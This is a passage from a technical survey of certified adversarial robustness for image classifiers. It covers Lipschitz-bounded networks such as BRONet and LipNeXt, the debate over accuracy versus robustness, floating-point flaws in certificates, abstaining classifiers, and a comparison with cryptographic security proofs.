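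*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this research, compares an ordinary 56-layer network with a 1-Lipschitz one, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For the 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of only 0.34 is enough to certify a radius of about 0.24. A large margin is therefore little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known.

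### BRONet and LipNeXt

Gradient descent does not keep matrices orthogonal, so designers have to enforce this property. In BRONet, Lai and colleagues compute each layer's matrix W from an unrestricted matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This W reverses every vector that is a combination of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to them unchanged. W is therefore a reflection, so it is orthogonal whatever values V takes during training. For convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, BRONet performs this calculation separately for each spatial frequency.

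Lai and colleagues also changed the training loss. A network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity and cannot give every picture a large margin, so their loss puts less weight on pictures that already have one, which frees capacity for the rest. The change raised the median certified radius on CIFAR-100 from 0.258 to 0.284.

Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University took a different approach in *LipNeXt*, published in January 2026. *LipNeXt* starts with orthogonal matrices and updates each one by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. The exact rotation is the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and computing it takes a lot of work. But large networks train in small steps, so the first few terms of the exponential's power series, such as I + A + A²/2, are accurate enough. To stop the errors from accumulating, *LipNeXt* replaces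 each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions, because its designers proved that a convolution acting on each channel separately, with edges that wrap around, preserves the signal's length only if it shifts the whole channel by a fixed offset, perhaps with a change of sign. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, a quarter of them move by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and the inverse matrix mixes them back. Another orthogonal matrix follows, and then the activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which preserves length, unlike ReLU. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 62%, because the network could not combine information from neighbouring pixels.

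The simpler operations make much larger networks practical. On the same hardware, a pass through the ImageNet training set took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Researchers usually test these networks at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Perturbations of these sizes, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, change each coordinate by 0.65, 1.3 and 1.9 brightness steps. The table gives accuracy in percent. AOL is an earlier design from 2022. "Generated" means the training set included pictures made by a diffusion model.

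| Network | Parameters | Training pictures | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | original | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | original | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | original | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | original | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | + generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
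| LipNeXt | 256 million | + generated | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | + generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At a similar size, LipNeXt certified more images than BRONet at every radius. On this dataset, its certified accuracy improved more from additional images than from additional parameters. Quadrupling its size without adding data lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points, a form of overfitting. Adding generated images to the training set of the 256-million-parameter network raised certified accuracy at that radius by 11.6 points. Doubling that network's size then added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at either of the larger radii.

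### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet networks have 1 to 2 billion parameters, which *LipNeXt* contrasts with at most 32 million in most earlier systems. But one earlier network in the paper's comparison, from 2023, has 1.1 billion. It certified 23% of pictures at 36/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced dataset with 200 labels. A LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certified 32%, so size alone did not produce the improvement.

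The designers trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, so each pair of columns below describes a different network. LiResNet is an earlier design by Kai Hu and others.

| Network | Parameters | Clean (trained for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (trained for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
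| BRONet + generated pictures | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The 8-point gain at radius 1 is over LiResNet, which is about 40 times smaller, because there was no BRONet result at that radius. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt beats the best BRONet by only half a point, with 23 times as many parameters. However, BRONet's training data included 2 million generated images, and nobody has reported how LipNeXt performs on ImageNet with the same addition.

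In further experiments on 400 of the thousand labels, widening the network from about 64 million to 1 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Adding layers stopped helping beyond 64. On the full dataset, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 50% would take about 21 more doublings, or a network two million times as large. One doubling is a weak basis for a forecast, but it suggests that size alone will not be enough.

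A perturbation of radius 1, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each coordinate by only two thirds of a brightness step, and one of radius 36/255 changes it by less than a tenth of a step. Randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser reached 54% certified accuracy at radius 1 in 2022, so LipNeXt's advantages are its speed and certificates that don't require sampling.

Rounding is a concern here, as it is for verifiers. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt saves time by training at low precision, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the accuracy of that arithmetic. If rounding raised the constant of each of 100 matrices by 0.1%, their product would be about 10% higher and the certified radii would be about 10% too large. Such errors have occurred before. When other researchers formally verified a certifier for Lipschitz networks, they found flaws in an earlier, unverified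 implementation. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98% of MNIST digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

### Do certificates work only for simple models?

Verification is no longer limited to simple models, if "simple" means having few parameters. Evans could fairly say in 2018 that it worked only for tiny models, but smoothing later certified classifiers with hundreds of millions of parameters, even before LipNeXt. Progress on other kinds of complexity has been slower.

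Architecture still seriously limits Lipschitz certificates. Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind modern language models, replaces each input vector with a weighted average of all of them, and the weights depend on products of the same vectors. For example, if the inputs are the three numbers 0, t and −t, and all of the layer's own weights are 1, then the first output changes (2t² + 1)/3 times as fast as the first input when that input moves slightly away from 0. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Attention's sensitivity is therefore unbounded, and no single Lipschitz constant covers every input. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, a constant exists, but it can be enormous.

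Researchers have built modified forms of attention with a known Lipschitz constant, but according to Brau and colleagues nobody has certified a transformer this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a transformer with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which makes any certified radius meaningless. LipNeXt uses some ideas from transformers but leaves out attention. Smoothing avoids the problem because it uses only the network's outputs.

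The range of tasks has also remained narrow, and nearly all of these results concern classification. Some groups have extended Lipschitz certificates to segmentation, which labels every pixel. In July 2026, *LipSSD* (2026) reported that nobody had yet extended them to object detection, which also has to locate each object. The LipSSD detector uses Lipschitz-bounded layers to resist attacks but issues no certificates, and it performs worse than a standard detector on clean images from one of its three datasets.

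The certified radius has grown least. LipNeXt certifies more images than its predecessors, but at the same small radii. Results from larger models have disproved the claim about parameter count, but they have not shown that certificates can cover the systems people now use most, or changes to an image that are large enough to see.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

All these networks are less accurate than ordinary networks on clean pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a loss can be unavoidable even with unlimited data. In their example task, each input has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of many weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

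With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless. But their average is +0.03 or −0.03, with an error of about 0.01, so it gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift this average from +0.03 to −0.03. The strong feature is immune to such a small change, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

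No classifier can achieve both the highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of those cases. An attacker can make ordinary inputs look exactly like these by reversing their weak features. The classifier then follows the weak features, which are now wrong, at least four fifths of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the same argument gives a limit of 76%.

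The example depends on inputs whose labels are uncertain. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real pictures are like this. On CIFAR-10, the closest test and training pictures with different labels were 0.22 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. They found similar gaps in MNIST, in a dataset of house numbers and in a subset of ImageNet, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

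If any two possible pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is always correct, even when a picture is changed by less than r. The changed picture is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the task.

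Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, object more directly to the constructed task, because two nearly identical inputs there can have different correct labels, whereas the definition of an adversarial example assumes that a small change leaves the correct label the same. They also cite a theorem by Klas Leino that extends the argument to certificates. For any separated classes, there is a function whose margin divided by its Lipschitz constant equals the exact distance to the decision boundary, so the simple Lipschitz check would certify the full distance. Approximating this function takes more capacity than robustness alone requires. Mangal and colleagues had an interest in the question, since two of them later developed LipNeXt, but the theorem does not depend on that.

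The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues had accepted that a perfect classifier might exist for a particular dataset even while trained networks relied on fragile features. The existence proof assumes that someone knows exactly which pictures belong to each class. Yang and colleagues found that acquiring this knowledge is the main difficulty. Their adversarially trained network resisted attacks on 93% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures but only 44% of the test pictures. Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, helped some of the training methods.

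Prach and Lampert (2024) proved in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that this difficulty can be extreme. They describe a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple learning algorithm always reaches 100% clean accuracy on them by using one fragile feature. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% accuracy under attack across the family. The robust features determine the label through a rule that differs from task to task, and the training examples contain too little information to identify it. Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that an algorithm can learn it from the available data.

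Robustness may also require larger models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that under certain conditions a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples of dimension d must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(nd/p). A smooth fit therefore requires about nd parameters, which is roughly 150 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and about 190 billion for ImageNet's 1.3 million. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out constants and real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) adds that without the original condition on the data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The law may help explain why LipNeXt, whose constant is fixed at 1, keeps improving on ImageNet as it grows.

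### Reading the measured gap

The largest CIFAR-10 network in the table classifies 92.7% of clean pictures correctly and certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255. Some of the 11% that are classified correctly but not certified may have an adversarial example inside the radius, and others may be robust pictures for which the bound is too loose. *LipNeXt* does not report accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on true robustness, so we cannot tell from its results how much of the gap is due to the loose bound.

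The gap therefore does not prove that clean and certified accuracy inherently conflict, and the trend is evidence against a strict conflict at this radius. Clean accuracy rose by 11 points and certified accuracy by 10.5 from the smallest LipNeXt network to the largest, which also had more data. The two could not have improved together if the earlier networks had already reached a fundamental limit.

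For a fixed network and dataset, however, designers do have to choose between clean accuracy and certified robustness at larger radii. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt classified 57% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but only 41% when trained for radius 1. On CIFAR-10, AOL certifies more pictures at 108/255 than any other network in the table trained without generated pictures, but has the lowest clean accuracy. The separation argument stops applying once the radius exceeds half the distance between classes, because the same altered picture can then be within the radius of real pictures from two classes.

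Better learning might remove the conflict at small radii, but the data and computation required could be prohibitive. According to Brau and colleagues, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. They also cite Bartoldson and colleagues, who used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack, without certification, and who project that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰.

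## What a valid certificate leaves unprotected

Every certificate described so far assumes an attacker who receives an ordinary picture, can change it by at most a fixed distance in some norm, and wants the network to mislabel it. Larger networks and better training raise the share of pictures that can be certified against this attacker, but they don't protect against attackers who violate these assumptions.

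### Attackers who ignore the norm

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, but found no convincing example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put stickers on it, cover it with a bag or knock it over. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers who haven't paid will put up with that. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

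A change that people barely notice can lie far outside the ball of allowed inputs. Suppose an ImageNet picture contains one vertical edge from top to bottom, with a brightness of 0.2 on one side and 0.8 on the other. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels by 0.6 in each of three channels. The ℓ2 length of this change is 0.6 × √672 ≈ 15.6, about five times the largest radius in the ImageNet results for randomized smoothing.

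Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest MNIST defense of the time, the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group, which had withstood ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only background pixels, by any amount, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused misclassifications, usually within about six attempts, although anyone could still read the digit.

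A proof that covers every change that preserves a picture's content would need an exact description of the inputs it covers, and nobody has one for "pictures that still show a stop sign". Gilmer and colleagues could see no obvious function that decides whether a change preserves content. Mangal and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can specify similarity of meaning formally enough to certify anything with it. A second neural network could check whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker could fool both networks.

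A small norm ball avoids this difficulty because every picture inside it has the same correct label as the original, so no person needs to look at them all. If the ball grows too large, it includes pictures of other things, and the original label is no longer correct for all of them. The ball is therefore better described as the largest region that researchers can label correctly and automatically than as a model of real attackers.

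Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can succeed with even less effort by submitting unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Certified networks are more vulnerable to this than ordinary ones. The largest LipNeXt network misclassifies 43% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, while the undefended classifier in the 2022 smoothing work misclassified 11%.

Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper about what follows. He argued that, for security, how easy an error is to find and repeat matters more than how many errors there are, and that designers should weight clean and attacked accuracy by how often they expect an attack. In the paper's example, one defended network was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. De Palma's certified CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 8/255 had 55% clean accuracy and 36% certified accuracy, while an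 ordinary network has about 95% clean accuracy and close to 0% under attack. By the same calculation, if all errors count equally, the certified network is the better choice only when attackers alter more than half of the inputs.

### Certificates for rotation and brightness

Some changes that exceed the norm limit can still be described simply. A rotation depends on one angle, and a brightness change on one number. *TSS* (Li, Weber et al., 2021) uses these simple descriptions to certify classifiers against rotation, scaling, blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast.

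Randomized smoothing can certify against brightness changes by adding noise to the brightness parameter instead of the pixels. The classifier takes a vote over copies of the picture, each made lighter or darker by a random amount with standard deviation σ. An attacker who shifts the brightness by b only moves the centre of this one-dimensional noise. With Gaussian noise, the winning label is safe as long as |b| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same formula as in ordinary smoothing. If the label wins 90% of the votes (p_A = 0.9), σ ≈ 0.31 covers shifts of up to 40% of the brightness scale. On an ImageNet picture such a shift has an ℓ2 length of about 155, but the certificate doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so it avoids the dimension problem of smoothing over pixels.

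Rotation is harder to certify because rotated pixels do not land on the grid, so software has to interpolate, and turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30. TSS therefore rotates the picture to many closely spaced angles (556 for a CIFAR-10 picture) and computes an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance between any rotation in the range and the nearest of these samples. It then uses ordinary pixel noise to certify each sample at a radius larger than that bound, so that the ℓ2 balls around the samples together cover every rotation in the range.

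The table gives results on 500 ImageNet pictures, in percent. The undefended classifier has 74.4% accuracy on clean pictures.

| Allowed change | Certified (TSS) | Under attack (TSS) | Under attack (undefended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
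| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |

For brightness, this guarantee is much stronger than any available for general ℓ2 changes. Under the strongest attack, the undefended classifier did about as well as the certified one for rotation and better for scaling. Li, Weber and colleagues explain that rotation or scaling alone is too weak to do much damage even to an undefended classifier, while certification lowers clean accuracy. An attacker who controls a single angle also has little to search, so testing many angles probably comes close to the true worst case, and a proof adds less than it would if there were too many possible attacks to try.

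Certifying one ImageNet picture took between about 200 and 2,000 seconds. Each certificate covers only the transformations it was computed for. A certificate for rotation does not apply if the attacker also dims the picture, so the designer has to foresee that combination and certify it separately. Stickers and substituted objects cannot be described by a short list of parameters to which smoothing could add noise.

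### A certificate for a wrong answer

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that a certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, whether or not the current prediction is correct. A picture that the classifier misreads can therefore have a certificate, and so can one that an attacker has already altered. Certified accuracy counts only pictures that the classifier gets right, which researchers can check because they know the correct labels of their test pictures, but a deployed system has no such labels.

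If a classifier ignores its input and answers "cat" on 75% of noisy copies of any picture, randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives every input a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.34. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test pictures show cats, the smoothed classifier would certify every picture and be right 10% of the time. All its certificates would be valid, because no change to the picture would alter the answer.

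An attacker can deliberately make a certified classifier give a wrong label with a strong certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi et al., 2020) showed that large changes to an image can do this while still looking natural. The certificate is valid because it describes the neighbourhood of the altered image, and the original lies outside it.

Cullen's group also reported in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) that certificates can help an attacker. An attack that used them fooled the classifier with changes whose median size was more than 10% smaller than in similar attacks. Cullen and colleagues therefore want designers to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They worry most that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will drop their other protections, which they call "security theater".

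A theorem from Mangal and colleagues' 2023 defense of certification seems to contradict all this. It applies to a system that checks every input and answers only if it can certify the prediction at radius ε. If an attacker has moved the input by at most ε, the certified ball contains the original input, so both inputs get the same prediction. In this sense, an input that passes the check is not an adversarial example.

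The two positions are compatible. The theorem assumes an attacker who stays within the limit, and Ghiasi and colleagues' attacker does not. The theorem also guarantees only that the prediction will be the same as for the original picture, and that prediction may already be wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate protects the prediction against attackers within the limit, but they disagree with Mangal and colleagues about how useful that guarantee is to someone running a system.

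An attacker who cannot change a system's answer may still make it refuse to answer, by pushing a picture close enough to a boundary that the check fails. Published accuracy figures don't fully reflect this risk. For a Lipschitz-bounded network, a change of length ε lowers the certified radius by at most ε, so a picture is sure to pass the check after an attack only if its original certified radius was at least 2ε. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 certifies 81.7% of pictures at 36/255 but only 68.6% at 72/255. If a system checks inputs at the smaller radius, an attacker limited to that radius may be able to force a refusal on the 13% of pictures in between.

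Mangal and colleagues defend robustness within the norm ball as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails under changes too small to see is unsafe, whatever else an attacker might do. They also argue that certification ends the cycle of attack and defense within its scope. This seems right, and no empirical defense does the same.

It is less clear how much meeting the minimum requirement contributes to broader security. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that norm-bounded robustness can improve robustness to other changes, and the rotation certificates in TSS are built from ℓ2 balls. But in the MNIST experiment, resistance to ℓ∞ changes gave no protection against altered backgrounds. Mangal and colleagues also concede that few practitioners use certified defenses and that many deploy models despite their vulnerability.

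### When the program departs from the proof

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can make a certificate false even for an attacker who stays inside the certified ball. In 64-bit floating point, for example, a computer that evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gets 0, because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If the computer subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. As with side channels in cryptography, the theorem remains true of the mathematical object but not of the device that implements it.

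Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show that floating-point rounding errors produce false certificates. They found inputs that a complete verifier had wrongly certified as robust. Rounding might not matter for a Lipschitz certificate, because it usually understates the true radius by a wide margin, while complete verifiers leave no safety margin.

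Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., 2025). Although Tobler and colleagues proved the certifier correct with Dafny, a tool for verifying software, and it calculates with exact fractions, the network it certifies still runs in floating point.

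Murray found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original networks, but with the usual 32-bit format they occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii people use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. False certificates have little practical importance for honestly trained networks.

Rounding errors become a practical problem when an adversary supplies the network. Murray added large constants to the values in one layer and subtracted their effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the constants cancel, so the Lipschitz bounds stay the same. In floating point, adding them causes small differences to be lost to rounding. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.3 to a million and subtracting the million again gives 0.3125. The altered MNIST network still classified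 98.3% of digits correctly, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of alteration produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not repair this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate allowance:

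margin > K · ε + D,

where K is the margin's Lipschitz constant in exact arithmetic and D bounds the effect of rounding on the margin for every input in the ball. The new check rejected all the false certificates and takes a few milliseconds per picture. On MNIST it reduced the share of certified pictures only from 95.7% to 95.5%, but on CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46% to 19%. Comparing the network with a more precise run of itself before deployment brought it back to 33%. CIFAR-10 suffers more because the rounding allowance grows with the size of the whole input, which is very large there compared with the radius. In 64-bit arithmetic the repair costs nothing, while in 16-bit arithmetic the check certified no pictures at all.

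Other tools guard against rounding errors by always rounding in the pessimistic direction. PyRAT, described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), does this for its own calculations, but only on ordinary processors, and users can turn it off for speed. GPUPoly, from *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), also allows for rounding in the network itself, whatever the order of the additions. This doubles the memory required and more than doubles the number of operations. In Murray's tests with 32-bit arithmetic, the allowances grew so large that GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of five networks.

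Szász and colleagues argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that verifiers check the full-precision model when they should check the deployed one. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular numerical precision or order of addition, according to Murray. A proof about the deployed network would have to specify such details, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the standard file formats for exchanging networks leave them out. Some researchers therefore translate the network into C code and verify that, but so far this works only for small networks.

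No tool yet closes every gap. Tobler and colleagues proved their program correct, but the proof assumes the network computes in exact arithmetic. Murray's theory covers floating point and has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, assumes exact arithmetic for both the network and its own calculations.

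### Arbitrary inputs, with the option to abstain

Shafi Goldwasser, who had helped to define the security of encryption in the 1980s, later worked on a guarantee for machine learning that has no norm ball. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker submit any inputs at all. In return, the classifier may refuse to answer some of them. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

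1. The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples.
2. The attacker, who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, chooses n test inputs of any kind.
3. The learner looks for another classifier c, from the same family as h, that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects every input on which c and h disagree.
4. The learner repeats step 3 on the remaining inputs until it finds no such c, and then answers what is left with h.

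Suppose each classifier in a family labels one interval of the number line "yes" and everything else "no". If the training examples at 2 and 5 are "yes" and those at 1 and 7 are "no", the true interval could start anywhere between 1 and 2 and end anywhere between 5 and 7. Intervals that fit the training data can disagree only in these two gaps, so a classifier that declines to answer there and answers everywhere else makes no mistakes.

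The general proof depends on one assumption, that the true labelling rule f belongs to the family. The trained classifier h agrees with f on the training examples. If h were wrong on many accepted test inputs, f would agree with h on the training examples but disagree with it on those inputs, and the search in step 3 would not have ended. So h makes few errors on accepted inputs once the search ends. The algorithm also rejects few ordinary inputs, because every c it uses agrees with h on the training examples and therefore on most inputs like them.

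This guarantee would cover a knocked-over stop sign as well as an invisible pixel change, but it needs much more data. Its strength depends on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Ordinary learning theory gives an error of about d/n when the test inputs resemble the n training inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve an error of about √(d/n) when the test inputs may come from anywhere, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in that setting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 1% requires 10,000d examples instead of 100d. For large neural networks, d is at least roughly the number of parameters, so a classifier with 300 million parameters would need about three trillion labelled pictures.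 ImageNet has 1.3 million.

The assumption about f is also hard to meet. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below about √η, so when η is 1%, their combined rate can be around 10%. The correct label of an input must also stay the same between training and use. Step 3 requires finding the best-fitting classifier in the family, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for neural networks.

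There is also no fixed limit on how many test inputs the classifier may reject. An attacker who sends only strange inputs may get no answers, which is safe but not always useful. The learner also needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to reject. Otherwise an attacker could find one input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it a thousand times, and each copy would look unremarkable by itself. A follow-up by Kalai and Kanade, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), refers to the proof that such a batch is necessary. The method could therefore work for a filter that reviews the day's uploads each night, but not for a car approaching an intersection, which can't wait for a batch.

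Goldwasser and colleagues tried a version of the method on handwritten letters. In one experiment, they trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture that included capitals. In another, they repeated the classifier's own mistakes many times. The simplest version of the algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals or adversarial inputs. Kalai and Kanade add that their algorithms, which also abstain, do not resist small perturbations, although they may at least abstain on the perturbed inputs.

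## Certificates and security proofs compared part by part

Certificates for neural networks and security proofs in cryptography both cover every attack in a stated class. They differ in which attacks the class contains, what the proof is about, and how often the protection may fail.

| Part of the guarantee | Certificate for a classifier | Security proof for a cryptographic scheme |
|---|---|---|
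| Attacker's computing power | Unlimited | Efficient algorithms only |
| Attacker's allowed actions | Change one input, up to the radius | Any strategy within the game |
| Unproved assumption | None | A stated problem is hard |
| Subject of the proof | One trained model at one input | Every key the scheme can generate |
| Time of the proof | After training, again for each input | Once, at design |
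| Measure of failure | Share of test inputs left uncertified | Negligible probability of a break |
| Way to strengthen it | None known that keeps accuracy | Raise the security parameter |

### Computing power and allowed actions

A certificate shows that no adversarial example exists within the radius, so a faster computer does not help the attacker. In this respect it resembles the one-time pad more than AES. The guarantee would still hold if P = NP were proved, and none of the cryptographic findings of late 2026 affects it.

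Cryptographers mostly settled for protection against efficient attackers, because unconditional secrecy needs very long keys. Garg, Jha and colleagues point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) that research on certified robustness, by contrast, tries to rule out even adversarial examples that no attacker could find in practice. They suggest "computational" certificates, which would only have to rule out successful attacks by efficient algorithms and might therefore prove more about existing defenses.

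They also restated robustness as a cryptographic game:

1. A challenger trains a classifier h on random examples, then draws a new input x with label y.
2. The attacker receives x and y, queries h as often as time allows, and returns an altered input x′.
3. The attacker wins if x′ is within the allowed distance of x and h gives it a wrong label.

Both kinds of guarantee can now be compared in the same units. The largest LipNeXt network certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, so no attacker, however powerful, should win this game much more than 18.3% of the time. Against AES in counter mode, an attacker who can try 2⁸⁰ keys has an advantage of about 2⁻⁴⁸, if AES is as strong as cryptographers believe.

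In his 2019 course, Evans divided an attacker's capabilities into information, actions and resources. Certificates hold against an attacker who knows every weight and has unlimited computing time, but who can take only one kind of action. In cryptographic games, the attacker has limited computing time and doesn't know the key, but can choose messages freely and see them encrypted.

### A measured share and a proved probability

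A cryptographic proof covers keys that nobody has generated yet, whereas a certificate covers only one network at one input. Retraining the network invalidates the certificate, and each new input needs its own. Lipschitz-bounded networks come closest to a guarantee for a whole scheme. Their designers prove before training that the Lipschitz constant will be at most 1 for every input, whatever weights the training produces. But the certified radius also depends on the margin, and nobody can prove in advance that the network will have large margins on new inputs or classify them correctly.

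Cryptographers can prove that an encryption scheme works correctly because they can define correctness as decryption returning the original message. Certifying that a prediction is correct would require the true label while the system is in use. Evans told his students that anyone who had a way of knowing that label would not need a classifier, and Brau and colleagues say no current method comes close to providing it.

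Certified accuracy is partly a proof and partly a measurement. Each certificate is a theorem (or, with smoothing, a statement with a small chance of error), but researchers estimate the share of correct, certified answers from a test set. Such an estimate cannot establish failure rates as low as those used in cryptography. Even if a network certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of similar pictures, or about 2⁻¹². To support a failure rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ this way, they would need about 10³⁹ labelled pictures.

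The two failure rates are also averages over different things. In cryptography the probability comes from the random key, which the attacker doesn't know, and the bound holds even for the messages that suit the attacker best. Certified accuracy is an average over pictures, and an attacker may be able to choose which pictures to attack. Evans's slides report an experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and an adversarially trained network. Attacking the pictures in random order took about 252,000 queries to succeed on 10% of them. When the attackers first estimated which pictures would be easy, it took 826 queries. That network had no certificates, but a white-box attacker facing a certified network can run the certification method and concentrate on the pictures that fail.

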